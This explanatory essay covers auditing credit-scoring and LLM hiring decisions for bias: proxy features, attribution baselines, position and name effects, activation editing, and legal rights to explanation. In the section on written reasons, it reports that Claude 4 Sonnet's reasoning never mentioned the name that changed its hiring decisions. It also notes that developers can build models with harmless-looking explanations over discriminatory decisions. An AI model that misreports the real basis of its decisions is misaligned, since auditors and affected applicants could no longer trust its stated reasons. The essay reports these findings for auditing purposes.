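score = 0.6 × income + 0.4 × postcode

Groups A and B have the same average income, 0.5. Their average postcode values are 0.8 and 0.3, because the groups tend to live in different areas. The average scores are 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62 for A and 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.42 for B, a difference of 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2. With a pass mark of 0.5, the average member of A gets a loan and the average member of B doesn't.

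Postcode here is a *proxy*, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one. A paired test runs the model on two inputs that differ in only one feature. It would miss the problem if the auditor varied only the applicant's group, because the model doesn't receive the group as an input and its output can't change. Changing the postcode from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the score by 0.2, but the auditor has to know to vary it.

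Attributions can help her find it. The baseline is the average applicant when the groups are equally large. This applicant has an income of 0.5, a postcode value of 0.55 and a score of 0.52.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attribution to income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean attribution to postcode | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum of mean attributions | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean score | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.2 |

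The differences in attribution add up to the difference in score for any complete method with a common baseline. Each applicant's attributions sum to her score minus the baseline score, so averaging over each group and subtracting one average from the other gives

sum over features of (mean attribution in A − mean attribution in B) = mean score in A − mean score in B

The baseline score cancels out when the two groups are compared, because it is the same for everyone. If the analyst instead compares each applicant with the average of her own group, the mean attributions are zero in both groups, and the chart no longer shows the gap of 0.2. An auditor who receives such a chart from a lender should therefore ask about the baseline first.

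In a weighted sum, each feature's share of the gap between two groups' average scores is the same for any baseline applied to both groups. When features interact, the share can depend on the baseline. Suppose the score is income × postcode, with values of 0.6 and 0.8 for everyone in group A and 0.4 and 0.3 for everyone in group B. The scores are 0.48 and 0.12, a gap of 0.36. Shapley values attribute half of that gap to postcode with a baseline of zero for both features, and 71% with a baseline of 0.5 for both, though the attributions add up to 0.36 either way.

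### A located gap and a justified one

The decomposition attributes the gap to postcode, but it doesn't show whether the lender is entitled to use postcode. Living in an area with high unemployment might make it harder for borrowers of any group to repay a loan. Or postcode might predict past repayment only because it indicates the borrower's group. The attributions are the same in both cases because they depend on the model, not on why people repay.

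The auditor needs repayment records to tell the two apart. If repayment varies with postcode among people from the same group with similar incomes, postcode carries information about repayment beyond group membership. Even then, someone has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies the difference in treatment, and examining the model can't settle that.

When a model has many features, no single one may explain much of the gap in scores. The same gap of 0.2 could come from 50 features, such as shopping habits and phone settings, that each contribute 0.004. If each feature's attributions have a standard deviation of 0.05 within a group, and the auditor has 1,000 applicants from each group, the standard error of a difference in means is about 0.0022. Fewer than half of the 50 features would then show a difference of more than two standard errors. If she checked them one by one, she could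 easily clear most of them and miss the total, so she should measure the gap in scores first and then divide it among the features.

### Disparities without sensitive inputs

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports the size of such gaps in 20,000 real applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The default rate within twelve months was 15.2%. None of the models received sensitive attributes.

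The disparate-impact ratio divides the rate of favourable decisions in the disadvantaged group by the rate in the comparison group. If the lender approved 60% of the comparison group, a ratio of 0.67 would mean it approved about 40% of the disadvantaged group. AUC measures accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a random good borrower above a random defaulter, so random guessing would score 0.5.

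| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Leaving out the sensitive attributes didn't produce equal outcomes. The more accurate neural network also had the larger disparity. This is consistent with it being better at extracting group information from the permitted features, but the comparison can't establish the reason. The ratio alone also can't rule out real differences in default risk between the groups.

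A second measure partly addresses that objection because it includes only applicants who would repay. With logistic regression, the favourable rate for the disadvantaged subgroup was still 16.5 percentage points lower. This gap is harder to dismiss, but a score can produce one without using a proxy improperly if the groups differ in measurable risk.

Alcarva also tried to reduce the disparity with adversarial debiasing, which trains the scoring model against a second model that predicts the applicant's group from the first model's output. This raised the ratio to 0.84 and kept the AUC above that of logistic regression. Reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others, raised the ratio to 0.85 but lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. For this lender, improving fairness by this measure required only a fairly small loss of AUC. Checking these results required data on group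 membership, so a lender that refuses to hold such data can't show that its model treats groups alike.

### Audits that depend on the training run

Suppose the lender also has a column for local house prices that is nearly a copy of postcode. Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem about retraining to an audit that checks which of two such features ranks higher. They conclude that if the proxy and the other feature are correlated and about equally important, an audit of a single model has about a 50% chance of flagging the proxy. Two auditors who each retrain the model with a different random seed would reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

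That figure is right when the two features are exactly interchangeable, but the stated conditions also allow a modest difference in their average importance. If the difference equals one standard deviation of the variation between training runs, and that variation is normal, two audits disagree 27% of the time, which is well below 50% but still too often for a regulator.

Their calculation for several protected attributes has the same weakness. For three attributes, each with an unstable proxy, they calculate a 1/8 chance of getting all three right. This assumes that every pair is a perfect tie and that the three errors are independent, but correlated features make independence doubtful.

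Auditors may not need to rank features at all. They can avoid most of the instability between training runs by reporting the gap in average scores between groups, with correlated features treated as a single item. Suppose one training run produces 0.6 × income + 0.4 × postcode and the next produces 0.6 × income + 0.4 × house prices. The ranking of postcode and house prices reverses, but if both have the same group averages, the gap between groups A and B is 0.2 under both models. The combined contribution of postcode and house prices to that gap is also 0.2 each time.

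The theorem matters most when a regulator approves a lender's method after seeing one model that the method produced. As with refusal letters, an audit of past decisions should examine the model that made them.

Developers can also build models whose explanations look harmless while the decisions discriminate, so an auditor needs to run the model herself.

### Legal duties to give reasons

American and European law both require some explanation of automated credit decisions, but providing these explanations doesn't amount to auditing for discrimination. Under the American rules, the letter to a refused applicant must give the actual principal reasons. In the example above, "postcode" could be an accurate reason, and members of groups A and B with the same postcode would get the same letter. An individual letter can't show the gap between the groups, which appears only when someone compares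 many applicants.

The leading case in the European Union began when an Austrian operator refused a customer a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month, according to SmarterArticles' essay *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The refusal followed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer asked how the firm had assessed her. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

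To satisfy this duty, the explanation has to let the person understand the decision and challenge it. Handing over the algorithm or listing every computational step isn't enough. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

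The Court suggested that a firm could state how far different personal data would have changed the result. Bilodeau and colleagues' results show that an attribution score generally can't provide this, but rerunning the model with the changed data can. For the lender with the postcode rule, an applicant with an income of 0.5 and a postcode value of 0.3 scores 0.42. It would be useful for her to know that she would have passed with an income of about 0.63, but she can't learn this from a postcode attribution of −0.1.

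Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Since Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, credit applicants may not be able to rely on it before the first of those dates.

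According to SmarterArticles, the revised Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers request a clear explanation, from 20 November 2026, whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. They can also ask for human intervention and a review. A reviewer could test a consumer's objection by rerunning the model, but with only a chart of attributions would have to take the lender's word for what the model does.

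## Finding bias and inconsistency in language models' decisions

A language model that screens job applicants receives a page of text rather than the fixed list of columns a credit model has, so an auditor has to decide what the text's features are before she can change one and run the model again.

### Features of a prompt

A feature can be anything in the prompt that the auditor can vary while keeping the rest fixed. The obvious choices are the candidate's name and the fields of the résumé, such as years of experience or daily rate. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) tested a less obvious one by describing two candidates with the same adjectives in a different order. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), each model compared two summaries of the same résumé, one of which it had written, so the feature was the summary's author. The order of the candidates, the description of the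 employer and the form of the requested answer are also features, although they carry no information about anyone's ability.

### Three ways to measure a feature's weight

*Token attribution* divides the model's score for an answer such as "Yes" among the words of one prompt, using methods such as Shapley values or integrated gradients. A *paired test* changes one field and compares the two answers. For example, *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026) generated over 14,000 synthetic Mexican CVs and switched only the perceived gender. A *factorial design* runs the model on every combination of values for several fields and estimates a weight for each field.

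These methods can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model gives candidates the following scores out of 10.

| Name | Experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Emma | 8.0 | 5.8 |

In a paired test, replacing Jack with Emma lowers the score by 0.2 on the experienced résumé and raises it by 0.2 on the inexperienced one. An auditor who tests only one résumé will find a bias in one direction and miss the other. The factorial design covers all four combinations of name and experience, and gives the name an average weight of 0 and experience a weight of 2.4. The auditor has to estimate the interaction separately. It is 0.4, the difference between the name's two effects.

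With the experienced Jack as the baseline, the Shapley values for the inexperienced Emma are 0 for the name and −2.4 for inexperience. The name gets 0 because its effect when it is changed before experience cancels its effect when it is changed after. Yet changing the name on Emma's résumé to "Jack" would lower its score by 0.2.

Token attribution has the advantage that it can point to a phrase nobody suspected, whereas the other methods test only the fields the auditor has chosen. But no word in a prompt stands for "listed first", so token attribution has nothing to assign the effect of position to. Paired and factorial tests also avoid most of the assumptions needed to read attributions causally, because the auditor makes the changes herself. However, a full factorial design gets large quickly, because the number of combinations doubles with every two-valued field, as it does for exact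 Shapley values.

### A weight for every résumé field

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used a factorial design at Malt, the European freelancer marketplace where they work. They built artificial profiles of software developers and paired each with 16 project briefs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that has since had several successors, rated the probability of hiring each developer from 0 to 10. It scored each of the 172,800 pairs three times, and the score varied between runs for only 2.48% of pairs. The paper describes its 10,800 profiles as every possible combination, but the values it lists would produce 21,600 combinations, so the design may be less complete than claimed.

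The researchers then fitted a weighted sum to the average scores. The reference profile is a man with a European name, a master's degree, a strong reputation on the platform and a perfect match with the brief.

| Change from the reference profile | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the brief requires presence | −0.5 |
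| Daily rate above or below the offer | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Similar but not identical skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female European name | +0.002 |
| Male Arabic name | +0.001 |

The effects of the names are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The weighted sum explains 90% of the variation in scores, and a random forest, which allows for interactions, explains only 93%. The weights are therefore a good summary of what the model did on these prompts.

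Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how each weight changes with the candidate's group to see whether the same weights apply to everyone. When the profile matched the brief perfectly, a candidate with an Arabic name scored 0.026 lower than an otherwise identical European man. But the model penalised Arabic-named candidates 0.071 less for inexperience and 0.068 more for having no reputation. Such a candidate therefore scores 0.045 higher than the European man if both are inexperienced, and 0.094 lower if neither has a reputation. An average over all profiles hides these differences because they are in opposite directions.

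The model penalized minority candidates more for a weak reputation, which supports the paper's conclusion that weak signals hurt them more. But it was more lenient with Arabic-named candidates on experience and skills, and with women on experience. The effects are small compared with the scores' standard deviation of 1.3, though they could still matter when a client hires only the top-ranked freelancer and several are nearly tied.

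The average for names was near zero in the original test, but female names lowered the score significantly when the researchers repeated it with writers of search-optimised web content. Names and education also had a larger share of the total weight when the model ranked three developers instead of scoring them separately. The shares have to add up to 100%, so some of that increase may simply reflect the smaller weights of experience and reputation in the ranking task.

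### When the order decides

When a prompt contains two candidates, their order is a feature. In the peer-reviewed study *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with a male and a female name swapped between the CVs. Across 30,690 valid decisions, the models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time and the female-named candidate 56.9% of the time. Twenty-one models significantly favoured the first position, and the other favoured the second.

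The CVs were synthetic and closely matched, which probably gave position and gender more influence than they would have between clearly unequal candidates. When the models rated each CV on its own, the gender difference was negligible. The difference also depends on what the models are asked to decide. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) found that most of 20 models selected women slightly more often for benefits such as promotions and loans, but selected men and women at nearly equal rates for layoffs and evictions.

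Rozado's hiring test swapped the names but kept the CVs in the same order. This gives a sound estimate of the average position effect because the order was random, but it can't separate quality from position for any one pair, which requires running the pair in both orders.

Suppose the log-odds of choosing a candidate (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing her to the probability of not choosing her) equal her advantage in quality, and whoever comes first gets a bonus of 0.4. The better candidate has an advantage of 0.2.

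| Position of the better candidate | Log-odds | Probability of choosing her |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 65% |
| Second | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 45% |

The quality difference is half the sum of the two log-odds, (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2, and the position effect is half their difference, (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4. Someone who ran only the second order would conclude that the weaker candidate was better.

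Two runs are enough if the software reports probabilities. If it reports only the chosen name, the auditor has to estimate each probability from repeated answers, and needs about 210 in each order before a quality difference of 0.2 is two standard errors above zero. If the software always takes the more probable answer, repeating the runs doesn't help, and the first-listed candidate wins in both orders whenever the quality difference is below 0.4.

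Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, report that order effects can lead models to choose a strictly inferior option, and that these effects are typically stronger than gender bias. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a more charitable interpretation, in which always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt forces a choice. In support, it found that averaging over both orders made a model's other choices easier to predict. This interpretation may well be right for near ties, but the candidate listed second still doesn't get the even chance they should have had.

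Position bias can also hide another preference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B picked product descriptions it had written in 63% of trials, but in 83% of the cases where it made the same choice in both orders.

It is unclear whether newer models are more consistent. *Utility Engineering* found fewer order effects in larger models, but *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Wu and Griffiths) found that the order of evidence affected newer models more than older ones. The direction of the bias is not predictable either. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compared pairs of items in two political science studies, and reversing the order changed the winner about 9% of the time in both. The model favoured the second item in one study but showed little preference for either position in the other. Repeating the same prompt changed the winner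 only 1.4% of the time, so an auditor who only does that will greatly overestimate the model's consistency.

In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), the preference for early options grew with the number of options. It persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering, so it was caused by the order of the options rather than by a preference for low numbers. Having a person choose instead may not help, since *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found a stronger position bias among humans than among AI agents in one experiment. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler remedy, which is to query the model several times with the candidates in different random orders and combine the results.

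### Bias that returns in realistic prompts

A paired test can miss bias when the prompt is too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real IT résumés to signal race and gender, then compared how often models recommended an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In short prompts, the racial gap was about two percentage points or less. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for one open model rose from 2 to 11 points.

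Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in the description of Meta caused the gaps, but deleting it did not remove them.

With the Meta description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "Yes" or "No". Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, and adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. The effect of a name depended on the combination of employer, answer format and cutoff, so auditors using different reasonable prompts could have reached different conclusions.

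Deleting the names would not have been enough either, because alumni group membership worked as a proxy for race. Membership of a group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, raised interview rates compared with membership of one at Georgetown or Emory.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. Using a separate set of invented cases, they found the direction in each layer along which prompts about Black and White people differ most on average, and another for men and women. During the hiring task, they moved every activation to the midpoint along these directions. If the two groups average 3 and 1 along one direction, activations at 2.7 and 0.8 both move to 2, so later layers receive the same value along that direction for both groups.

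The edit kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college memberships, although the researchers had found the directions from names and explicit labels in quite different texts. This is fairly good evidence that the bias depended on a general internal representation of race and gender. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also requires access to the activations, so an employer using a closed model can't apply it.

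### Internal differences without different decisions

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a subtler problem, in which a model's internal activity differs between groups but its decisions don't. They studied three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For each model, they averaged the activations on sentences by self-described experts and subtracted the average for novices, which gave a direction for competence. The competence score was how far new activations pointed in that direction. They derived a second direction from résumés that did or didn't suit the job.

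To test whether these directions affect decisions, the researchers steered the models along them while the models judged 111 résumés for an IT job. Each résumé appeared under four names, one each signalling a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. The table gives the percentage of candidates hired.

| Model | Direction | Steered up | Not steered | Steered down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
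| Gemma-2-2B | Competence | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Job fit | 50.7 | 48.9 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Competence | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Job fit | 81.1 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Competence | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Job fit | 100.0 | 95.3 | 2.7 |

Steering down along the competence direction always reduced hiring, but steering Gemma-2-9B up changed nothing. The paper reports no comparison with a random direction, so part of the reduction could come from disrupting the model. The steering strengths it lists are also five to ten times the whole difference between expert and novice sentences, so the results don't show how the change a name makes along this direction would affect hiring.

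Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. Gemma-2-2B, for example, accepted between 52 and 56 of the 111 résumés in each of the four groups. A real difference could have gone undetected, because the confidence intervals extend about nine percentage points either way and treat the groups as separate samples. Every group had the same résumés, so counting those whose decision changed with the name would be a more sensitive test.

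The claim about hidden bias is less well supported. According to the main text, the internal signals in the hiring task differ between groups, but the appendix reports no significant differences in either score. The paper's other evidence comes from career questions in which the user mentions a personal detail, such as being a woman or having a low income. The researchers compared the competence score with the reading level of the answer. The text describes internal gaps by race, but according to the main figure's caption, the differences by gender and race were not significant. Income did affect the competence score, but it also affected the reading level, so that bias was visible in the answers.

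The text also states that mentioning the user's occupation reduces the internal gaps, but according to the caption, it often increased them in Gemma-2-9B. The appendix reports significant gaps within particular occupations. However, with 20 occupations, several personal details and three models, some such gaps would appear by chance.

Under Fuentes and Mueller's definition, a clear internal gap would be bias even without a gap in decisions, because an irrelevant attribute would be affecting the model's estimate of a person's ability. A practical argument supports this definition. Suppose a model hires everyone with an internal score above 5, and one group's scores are 0.1 too low. If nobody scores close to 5, no decision changes. But if the cutoff rises to a level where many candidates are nearly tied, the same gap can make the model reject people it would otherwise hire. This could explain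 the bias that appeared when Karvonen and Marks asked for only the top 10%.

A name may shift a model's job-fit score without the later layers using that shift. In Gemma-2-9B, the average score was about 16.0 for Black-sounding names and 15.4 for White-sounding ones, yet the model hired 78.4% of both groups. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher competence scores than accepted ones, even though steering the score up made the model hire more often.

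An internal gap seems better treated as a warning than as a finding of discrimination. To establish discrimination, a researcher would have to remove only the part of the activation that changes with the name and show that some decisions change, preferably with a realistic prompt and a strict cutoff. Karvonen and Marks met this standard when they removed the race and gender directions and closed a gap in actual recommendations.

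### Written reasons

A language model can also explain its decision in words. This explanation is a self-reported attribution, and a paired test can check it. If changing the name changes the decision, a complete explanation must mention the name.

Karvonen and Marks applied this check to the models that gave reasons and still showed a significant gap. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which reasons at length before it answers, in a setting where it recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name, and none of the reasoning acknowledged this. A few of those decisions may have changed by chance, but chance can't explain the consistent gap.

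Newer models have replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which dates from 2025. The result may not hold for them, but the check is easy to repeat.

A model's written reasons are sometimes accurate. In Hoffmann and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.0 Flash's output included the reason that a low daily rate "may indicate limited experience", and the factorial test confirmed that low rates reduced the score. The output also described working hours as negotiable, and a preference for part-time work had no significant effect. Such reasons can suggest which fields to test, but a field they don't mention may still affect the score.

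Asking for reasons can also change the decision. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave older models such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4 résumés with different names and pronouns. When the prompt required a reason, the models were 15% to 40% less likely to hire, depending on the rest of the prompt. If an employer normally collects yes-or-no answers and asks for reasons only during an audit, the auditor may see explanations of decisions the system would not otherwise have made.
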